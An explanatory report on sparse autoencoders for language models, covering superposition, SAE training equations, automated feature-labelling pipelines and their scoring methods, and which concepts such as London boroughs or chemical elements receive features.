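# Sparse autoencoder features trained on text: missing concepts and subjective labels

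## What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person could name, such as a language, a landmark or a kind of programming error. They first used SAEs on small language models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on their own commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

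### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, based on that token and the text before it. This list is a vector called the activation at that layer and token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

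An activation is hard to interpret one number at a time. At some points in the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, and few neurons in language models respond to only one kind of text, such as legal text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

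*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the explanation that most later work relies on. In their account, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. A space has only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. They call this superposition. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and seems to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

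They showed that this can happen by training tiny networks to store five artificial properties, of varying importance, in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each property absent 80% of the time), it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, where the presence of one property makes its neighbours look faintly present too. Rare properties seldom occur together, which limits this problem. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large spaces can hold many properties with little interference.

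Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their toy results apply to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work on meaningful concepts whose geometry is more complicated than the single directions an SAE is trained to find.

Papers on superposition use "feature" for what the network represents, while papers on SAEs use it for the units of the SAE. Whether the two match is disputed, so this report gives them different names. A concept is something that a person can name and a model may represent. A feature is one unit of an SAE, with a strength on each token and a direction in activation space. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, counts a feature as interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, a standard that many features may not meet.

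### The equations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

`f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

W_enc is a grid of learned numbers with one row per feature, b_enc holds one learned offset per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

`x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec`

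Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt activation is therefore a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. The set of features is called the dictionary. Researchers choose its size before training and normally make it much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation, to leave room for concepts in superposition.

That creates a difficulty. With more directions than dimensions, many different combinations rebuild the same activation equally well, and training needs some ground for preferring one. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, provides it:

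`loss = ||x - x_hat||² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_m)`

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ leaves few features active but loses information, while a low λ rebuilds the activation well but uses a larger, less readable set of features. An SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

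### A worked example

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers, and its SAE has three features: French, cooking and law. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show when packing works and when it fails. To keep the sums short, the encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues' encoder did, and the offsets are zero.

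A French text produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder multiplies it with each direction and gets 2 for French, −1 for cooking and −1 for law. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, leaving only French at strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is the original activation. The strengths 3, 1 and 1 would also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. But with λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for those strengths and 0.2 for French alone, so the sparser solution has the lower loss.

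Three more activations go less smoothly:

| Concepts in the text | Activation | Scores: French, cooking, law | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| French at 2, cooking at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| French at 2, cooking at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
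| Chess at 2, with no feature for it | (0, 2) | 0, 1.73, −1.73 | 0, 1.73, 0 | (−0.87, 1.5) | 1 |

When French and cooking are equally present, the correct two features fire, but at half the strength they should. When cooking is fainter than French, its feature stays at zero, even though cooking is in the activation and the dictionary has a feature for it. The invented model also stores a fourth concept, chess, along the direction (0, 1), but the SAE has no feature for chess. The cooking feature is nearest to that direction, so it fires at 1.73. Someone looking only at the features would conclude that the text was about cooking. Only the reconstruction error reflects the missing feature, and it looks no different from the error on an ordinary French recipe.

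Using only two dimensions exaggerates these errors. In a space of 512 or more dimensions, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, and a trained encoder can learn rows and offsets that filter out some of the interference. But the equations don't rule out the same errors in larger spaces.

### Variants, dictionary size and what is left over

The sparsity penalty has the side effect of pulling every strength towards zero. In the example, a strength of 1.95 for the French text gives a slightly lower total loss than the correct 2, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this problem with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes the number of active features in advance, no penalty is needed, and the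 loss is just the reconstruction error.

A fixed k allows the same number of features for every token, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, so applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, and found that their SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

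Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. These figures overstate what the SAEs contain, because some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead and 65% in their largest, which left roughly 12 million alive in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% by changing the training method.

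Even the large dictionaries miss a good deal of what is in the activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the rebuilt ones, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some of what the dictionaries miss may be noise, but some of it is presumably concepts.

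### What "trained on text" means

An SAE takes a language model's activations as input, not text. To produce its training data, researchers run a large collection of text through a trained model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation vector at one chosen layer for each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of these vectors, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on vectors from 40 billion tokens.

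What an SAE learns therefore depends on its training text, including the length of the passages. If a concept never comes up in the text, none of the activations used for training contain it, and learning it would not reduce the SAE's error. Gao and colleagues fed their models 64 tokens at a time, and Bussmann and colleagues at most 128, so those SAEs could not learn anything that a model represents only deep into a long document or conversation. A trained feature can still respond to kinds of input that were not in the training data. Templeton and colleagues trained on text alone, and several of their features also fired on images of the things they seemed to stand for.

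The SAE's training loss doesn't specify which concepts to find or reward features for being understandable, and the resulting features come with numbers rather than descriptions. Someone had to inspect feature A/1/3450 in the work of Bricken and colleagues to learn that it fires on Arabic script. The usual method is to collect the feature's top-activating examples, the snippets from a sample of text on which it fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A short description of what they share becomes the feature's label, which is now usually written by another language model.

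### Testing a feature

The Arabic-script feature is a good case for the remaining terms, because the characters themselves settle whether a token belongs to the concept.

A feature's specificity is how often the text that activates it fits its label. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic script feature. That share rose with activation strength, from 25% when the feature was weakly active to 98% when it was strongly active. Top-activating examples come from the strongest activations, so they show a feature at its most specific.

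Sensitivity, conversely, is how often the feature fires on text that fits its label. The Arabic feature did less well on this measure, because it missed the common prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, on which a different feature fired. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found three features for apostrophes, each of which fired in different contractions. Such gaps don't show up in top-activating examples, which include only text on which the feature fired.

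Steering means raising or lowering a feature inside the model and watching how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from one to ten, held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value, and found that the continuations were consistent with their interpretation of the feature. They checked this because an SAE trained on activations could in principle learn patterns in the text that the model never uses. Steering is evidence that the model does use the feature's direction.

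To build a probe, by contrast, researchers pick a concept, collect examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two apart. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

### Three questions about a concept

People who say that an SAE "has no feature for deception", or that it has one, may have any of three things in mind.

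One question is whether the language model represents the concept at all. Researchers usually test this with probes. A successful probe is fairly good evidence that the information is there, but no evidence that the model uses it. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent. For example, Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two rare concepts lie at opposite ends of one dimension. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half the variance of either concept, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

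Another question is whether the SAE has a feature for the concept. A model can represent a concept that its SAE has no feature for, as the invented model above did with chess. To test for this, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on known concepts and searched the dictionary for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. They concede that the method assumes a good deal about which concepts are natural. It also always returns a best match, which may be poor.

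The last is whether the label describes the feature correctly. Gao and colleagues cite a case from earlier work in which the unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. Such labeling errors are easy to confuse with defects in the feature itself. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" does not fire on a harmful request, the label may be too broad, or the feature may have missed a case it should have caught.

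Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two by leaving labels out. They studied an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they gave a language model examples of text that activated it, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated it. For most features, the count was high. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The true share may be higher, since the method had already excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. Most of the new texts that failed to activate a feature did fit it, because human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of them as indistinguishable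 from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

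## How a language model is prompted to label a feature

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model, the labeller, to write the labels. Another model, the scorer, then tests each label by using it to predict where the feature fires in other text. The labeller's prompt contains a few snippets on which the feature fires, but not the feature's direction or the rest of the text sample. In one widely used pipeline, the prompt includes 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens from a sample of 10 million. The label therefore depends heavily on which snippets are chosen.

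### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

The method was first used to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran a large text sample through GPT-2 XL, recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token, and gave GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations. Accounts differ on how many excerpts were used. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five going to GPT-4. In the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

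The prompt gave GPT-4 each excerpt with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. To test the label, GPT-4 read it along with some new excerpts and predicted the activation on every token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI, where the work took place, reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. A low score can mean that the labeller missed a pattern or that the neuron has no simple pattern to find. Atkinson and Feucht describe a relevant experiment in which the OpenAI team searched one layer for directions in activation space that were easy to label, adjusting each direction to raise its score. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.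 The search optimised the same score that it reports, so 0.718 overstates how easy the directions are to label. The result still suggests that neurons were a poor choice of unit, which is also the argument for SAEs.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features later that year. Their features scored better on average than the model's own dimensions, though the advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer. Individual labels could still be poor. They list the first five features of one dictionary, in arbitrary order. GPT-4 labelled one of them "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19, and another "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11. The highest-scoring of the five labels, at 0.57, was for the number 5 but also included personal names and some nouns. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found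 high error rates in neuron labels, even among those in which GPT-4 was most confident.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the layout of the prompt was part of the problem. The token-by-token list takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, and a person would struggle to read it. They tried showing the excerpt as normal text, with the most active tokens in brackets, in a list underneath, or both. With GPT-3.5 as the labeller, the plainest version, which was the text plus a list of active tokens, raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated the labels without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. An awkward layout apparently matters less with a stronger labeller, but the new prompts also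 used 42% to 62% fewer tokens, and later pipelines mostly show whole text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still uses the old layout on its *oai_token-act-pair* page, which lists labels written by newer models such as GPT-4o.

### Collecting and cutting the text

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper pipeline for labelling SAE features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and released it as a software library called delphi. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls delphi the current standard for this task.

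The first step is to find where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues took 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, split them into 256-token passages, and ran them through the language model and its SAE. They recorded which tokens each feature fired on and how strongly.

A feature that never fires on this sample gets no label, even though it may fire often on other text. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired at most 200 times. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's own training text, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. Using passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, also reduced the share that never fired on the original collection, to 5%.

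Next, the software picks the snippets for each feature and cuts them to a window. Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active token anywhere in the window. Short snippets make labelling cheap, at about $200 for a million features by their estimate, but they leave out any context beyond the window. If a feature fires on the answer to a question asked two pages earlier, the labeller gets the answer without the question. Paulo and colleagues expected to label such features badly and left them for later work.

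The software also gives the labeller and the scorer separate sets of snippets, so that a label can't score well just by describing the particular snippets it came from.

### What the prompt contains

Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the active tokens in each snippet, using a single pair for adjacent tokens. Beneath the snippet, they list the active tokens again with their strengths. At the start of the prompt, they describe the labeller as a careful AI researcher investigating patterns in language. They explain that the bracketed words matter and that the numbers show how much each one matters, then ask for a short description of what the examples have in common. The labeller may ignore uninformative examples, should not mention the brackets, and must not offer a list of alternatives. The label goes on the last line, where the software can extract it.

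Two of these instructions affect the label. A labeller that may skip uninformative examples can also skip those that don't fit the label it is considering. If it must also give a single description, it has no good way to report that a feature fires on two unrelated things. It can describe one of them or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

The prompt also includes a few solved examples, and one of them uses three snippets with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The label supplied for them is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." In an optional version of the prompt, the labeller reasons in stages before it answers:

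1. It lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them.
2. It writes down what the snippets share more generally, including the words around the marked ones.
3. It forms a hypothesis and writes the label.

The solved example shows why this might help: the first pass finds the idioms, and a second look finds the positive sentiment. In practice, the reasoning made almost no difference. The median score stayed at 0.76 on the fuzzing test and went from 0.74 to 0.73 on the detection test. Labelling also took much longer, so Paulo and colleagues left the reasoning out of their main runs. In an earlier post, from July 2024, EleutherAI had found that the extra steps led labellers to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the score by only about 0.01 on either test.

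The 2024 post also tried adding a list of the tokens that the feature promotes. A language model finishes its work on each token by multiplying an activation by a grid of numbers, W_U, which gives every possible next token a score. Multiplying the feature's direction d by the same grid shows which tokens the feature makes more likely, if one ignores what the layers in between might do to it:

`promoted scores = W_U d`

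The prompt includes the tokens that the feature promotes most. One feature in Pythia, a small open model, fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, and the labeller at first found no connection between them. The tokens it promoted included "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. Given this list, the labeller wrote that the feature had to do with female pronouns, which the tokens the feature fired on would not have suggested by themselves.

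Features like this one are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Across all the features tested, though, the extra information did not significantly improve the scores. This may be partly due to the scoring method, because a scorer that sees only the input text has to infer where a female pronoun is likely to come next. Researchers can also give a labeller other evidence, such as the effects of steering.

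Delphi has since gained a prompt that includes counterexamples. According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the guide to the software, the prompt can show the labeller up to 15 snippets on which the feature fires and up to 5 on which it does not. The software picks counterexamples that are similar in meaning to the snippets on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on news about earthquakes but not floods, snippets about floods should keep the labeller from writing "natural disasters".

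Above a certain model size, the choice of labeller made little difference in Paulo and colleagues' tests. Llama 3.1 70B (an open model from Meta), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human who labelled 100 features all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75, against 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that expert researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model, scored only 58%, compared with 84% for delphi and 82% for an AI agent that ran its own experiments. The post takes this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. The experts may also have written labels that suited human readers better than the scorer, a difficulty that EleutherAI had raised in 2024.

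### Three ways to score a label

#### Simulation

Simulation is the original test from Bills and colleagues, in which the scorer predicts the activation on every token. If a_i is the real activation on token i, s_i the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is the Pearson correlation:

`r = Σ(a_i - ā)(s_i - s̄) / √( Σ(a_i - ā)² · Σ(s_i - s̄)² )`

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions unrelated to the real values. Suppose an invented feature fires on words for cancelling things. On the five tokens of "the concert was called off", its activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6. A scorer with a good label might predict 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, which gives r = 0.97. Doubling all the predictions would not change r, because correlation does not depend on scale. If the label were "cultural events", the scorer might predict 5 on "concert" and 0 elsewhere. Then r would be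 −0.40, even though the feature does fire in this snippet, because the scorer predicted the activation on the wrong word.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must give a number for every token. Researchers have therefore usually run it on only a few snippets per feature, often a mix of random text and the snippets that activate the feature most strongly.

#### Detection

For detection, the scorer reads the label and a whole snippet and answers one question: does this snippet fire the feature? It need not say which token is responsible. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 activating snippets, five from each tenth of the range of strengths, and 20 random snippets on which the feature was silent. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

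`balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))`

TP and FN are the numbers of activating snippets that the scorer accepts and rejects, and TN and FP are the numbers of silent snippets that it rejects and accepts. The scorer that accepts every snippet now gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues used 100 snippets of each kind, so their balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. They call the two halves of the formula sensitivity and specificity, treating the label as a test for the feature. Their sensitivity corresponds to what the previous section called the feature's specificity.

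#### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer is given snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens match the label. In the 2024 version, every snippet activated the feature. The researchers took seven snippets from each tenth of the activation range. They marked the tokens that activated the feature in five of them and random other tokens in the other two. With the label "words for cancelling things", the scorer should accept "the concert was called off" if "called off" is marked and reject it if "concert" is marked.

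Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right tokens, while detection tests whether it picks out the right passages. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but detection was harder because nearly any passage contains such a verb. Similarly, a label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer easily matched a marked address to the label, but could not predict which part of an address the feature fired on.

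Over 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The two newer tests, detection and fuzzing, are also cheaper. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost per 100,000 features at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and $3,600 for the cheaper of two forms of simulation. All three scores have flaws, and a poor label can sometimes do well on them.

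### One invented feature and two labels

The cancellation feature can serve to follow the process from beginning to end. Its five strongest snippets in a text sample might be these, with the active token in bold and the strength after it:

- all trains to Leeds **cancelled** until Monday (10)
- storm forces airport to **cancel** departures (9)
- ferry crossings **cancelled** in high winds (9)
- the 8.15 was **cancelled** again (9)
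- commuters stranded after buses **cancelled** (8)

A sensible labeller would write something like "cancellations and other disruption to public transport". Every snippet supports it. Now suppose the software had picked snippets from across the range of strengths:

- all trains to Leeds **cancelled** until Monday (10)
- the wedding is **off** (7)
- they **dropped** plans for a summer fair (5)
- organisers **scrapped** the marathon (3)
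- rain **stopped** play (1)

The label might now be "words saying that a planned event will not go ahead". The last snippet doesn't quite fit, but the labeller may ignore it.

To compare the labels by detection, a scorer reads each of them with ten new snippets, five of which fire the feature:

| New snippet | Strength | Answer with the transport label | Answer with the event label |
|---|---|---|---|
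| the last train to York was cancelled | 10 | yes | yes |
| airline cancels forty flights | 8 | yes | yes |
| the concert was called off | 6 | no | yes |
| they have shelved the spring parade | 4 | no | yes |
| referee abandoned the match at half-time | 2 | no | no |
| the flight landed an hour late | 0 | yes | no |
| the train to York leaves at noon | 0 | no | no |
| a parade through the old town | 0 | no | no |
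| the court upheld the ruling | 0 | no | no |
| simmer the onions until soft | 0 | no | no |

With the transport label, the scorer accepts two of the five activating snippets and rejects four of the five silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6. With the event label, it is ½ × (0.8 + 1) = 0.9. If the test had used only the two strongest activating snippets, the transport label would also have scored ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9, and nobody would have noticed that it misses the other three.

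### The strongest examples or a spread

Paulo and colleagues made this comparison on more than 500 features of the Gemma 2 9B SAE. They labelled each feature from its strongest snippets alone, from snippets drawn at random from all those on which it fired, and from snippets drawn in fixed numbers from each part of the range. The activating snippets in the test always covered the whole range, ten from each tenth. The table gives median scores, with labels taken at random from other features as a baseline:

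| Snippets shown to the labeller | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Fixed numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between features. When the labeller saw only the strongest snippets, the middle half of the features ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 on fuzzing. The strongest snippets did best on a further test, which uses a small text-comparison model to measure how similar a label and a snippet are. They scored 0.70, against 0.68 and 0.66 for the other sampling methods. Showing the labeller 40 snippets instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score only from 0.73 to 0.76, and showing it 60 did not raise the score further.

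For individual features, the choice of snippets can matter much more, in either direction. For one feature, the strongest snippets led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest snippets led to a label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample led to a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than a random label.

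Both outcomes make sense if some weak activations are real but less typical cases, as with Buffy, and others are closer to noise. A labeller that never sees the less typical cases would write too narrow a label, and one that has to account for the noise would find only what all English sentences share. Labels written from the strongest snippets also worked better for ruling out text that did not activate the feature, but worse for recognising text that activated it more weakly.

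The average advantage of the wider samples depends partly on the test, because a label scores better when the snippets used to write it resemble those in the test, as EleutherAI noted in 2024. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest snippets, as researchers commonly did, would have hidden the weakness of the narrow labels. A narrow label may still be enough for someone looking for a feature that reliably means food when it fires strongly, but a wider one is better for someone who wants to know what the feature means every time it fires.

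Some newer methods still start from the text with the highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to describe neurons that respond to more than one thing. It bases its initial guesses on the highest-activating text and writes a separate description for each group of texts that activate a neuron.

### A protocol from 2026

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used a mixture of both kinds of snippet when testing a fix for a defect in SAE training. In many language models, a few enormous values dominate the activations, so most of the variation lies along a single direction. SAEs use some of their features to reconstruct that direction, and these features change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, added it back afterwards, and used automatic labels to check whether the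 features became easier to describe.

They tested one ordinary and one corrected SAE on each of eight models, from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. All the text came from Wikipedia articles. From each SAE, they took the 100 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, and 100 alive features chosen at random. The labeller's snippets came from one set of articles, with about 500,000 tokens, and the scorer's came from a separate set of the same size. Neither set overlapped with the text they had trained the SAEs on.

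For each feature, the labeller received up to ten of the strongest snippets and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero strengths. A full set had 30 snippets, about half of them from the strongest quarter. Each snippet consisted of the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. Later tokens cannot affect a token's activation in these models, so the snippets included only text that could affect it. Paulo and colleagues' window can start with the active token, in which case the rest of the window has no effect on that token's activation.

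Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, each labelled every feature and then scored the other's labels. The prompt specified one sentence, with a limit of 120 tokens. The models generated labels without random sampling, always using the most probable next token.

The test was a form of detection. The scorer read the label and a snippet, and answered yes or no to whether the feature fired. Instead of counting the answers, Delisle and Tan measured how much more probable the scorer found "yes" than "no", and used this to rank the snippets. Their score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen activating snippet ranks above a randomly chosen silent one:

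`AUROC = P(score of an activating snippet > score of a silent snippet)`

As with balanced accuracy, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect label scores 1. With ranking, a scorer that answers yes too often doesn't lower the label's score, as long as it favours yes more strongly on the activating snippets than on the others. The test for each feature used up to 50 activating snippets from across the four quarters and 50 random snippets on which the feature was inactive. A harder version replaced the random snippets with up to 50 on which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active.

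On the randomly chosen features of the ordinary SAEs, average scores for the eight models ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 when Qwen wrote the labels and from 0.70 to 0.79 when Mistral did. With the harder snippets, the averages dropped to between 0.64 and 0.71 for both labelers. So a typical label separated its feature fairly well from unrelated text, but considerably less well from the feature's near neighbours.

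Labels for the most important features scored worse. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three Pythia models, Qwen's labels for these features scored between 0.47 and 0.57 against random snippets, which is close to guessing. The correction raised the average from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, but scores fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

Swapping the two models' roles also changed the results. For the important features of GPT-2's ordinary SAE, the average was 0.47 with Qwen as labeller and Mistral as scorer, and 0.67 with the roles reversed, using the same features and snippets. Because both roles changed at once, the higher average could be because Mistral wrote better labels or because Qwen was better at applying them.

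## London boroughs and chemical elements: which concepts get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE, which had 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32 boroughs, so the search found no feature for around 13 of them.

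They also ran the search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to learn what decides whether a concept gets a feature. It depends in large part on how often the concept comes up in text, relative to the number of alive features in the dictionary. Other researchers have since found that the SAE's random initialization and design matter too.

### From a concept to its feature

Labelling normally starts with a feature and ends with a description. The completeness test started with a concept and looked for its feature, in three steps:

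1. The researchers ran a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", through the model and recorded which features fired on the last token.
2. They took the five features that fired most strongly and had Claude 3 Sonnet label each one.
3. A human rater read the five labels and judged whether any of them specifically gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

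Under the last rule, a label can be narrower than the concept but not broader. A feature for Feynman's lectures would presumably count as a feature for Feynman, but a feature for physicists would not.

For the follow-up, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and included both concepts that are common in text and ones that are rare. They estimated how common each concept was by counting how often its name appeared with a space on either side in a stand-in for the SAE's training text. This overcounts a few concepts, such as lead, because the word "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal.

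Elements almost always had a feature if the text mentioned them often, and had none if it mentioned them rarely or never. The other three categories followed the same pattern. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and how often a concept had to appear to get a feature was similar in all four categories.

### One over the number of alive features

For each of their three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues worked out how common a concept had to be before it was more likely than not to have a feature. The threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

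`threshold frequency ≈ 1 / number of alive features`

For the largest dictionary, with its 12 million or so alive features, that is about 0.000000083, or 83 mentions in every billion tokens. A concept with 1,000 mentions per billion tokens is far above that and very probably has a feature. A concept with 10 is far below it and probably has none. The same sum for all three dictionaries gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive features | Mentions per billion tokens at 1 / alive |
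|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 12 times as many alive ones, so its threshold is about 12 times lower. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of alive features, the three curves nearly coincided. The curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic frequency scale, so the threshold marks the middle of a gradual rise, with some concepts above it lacking a feature and some below it having one.

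They tentatively suggest that the formula is related to Zipf's law. In many collections of text, the nth most common item is about 1/n times as common as the most common one. If an SAE with N alive features had one for each of the N most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest of those concepts would be proportional to 1/N, as the threshold is.

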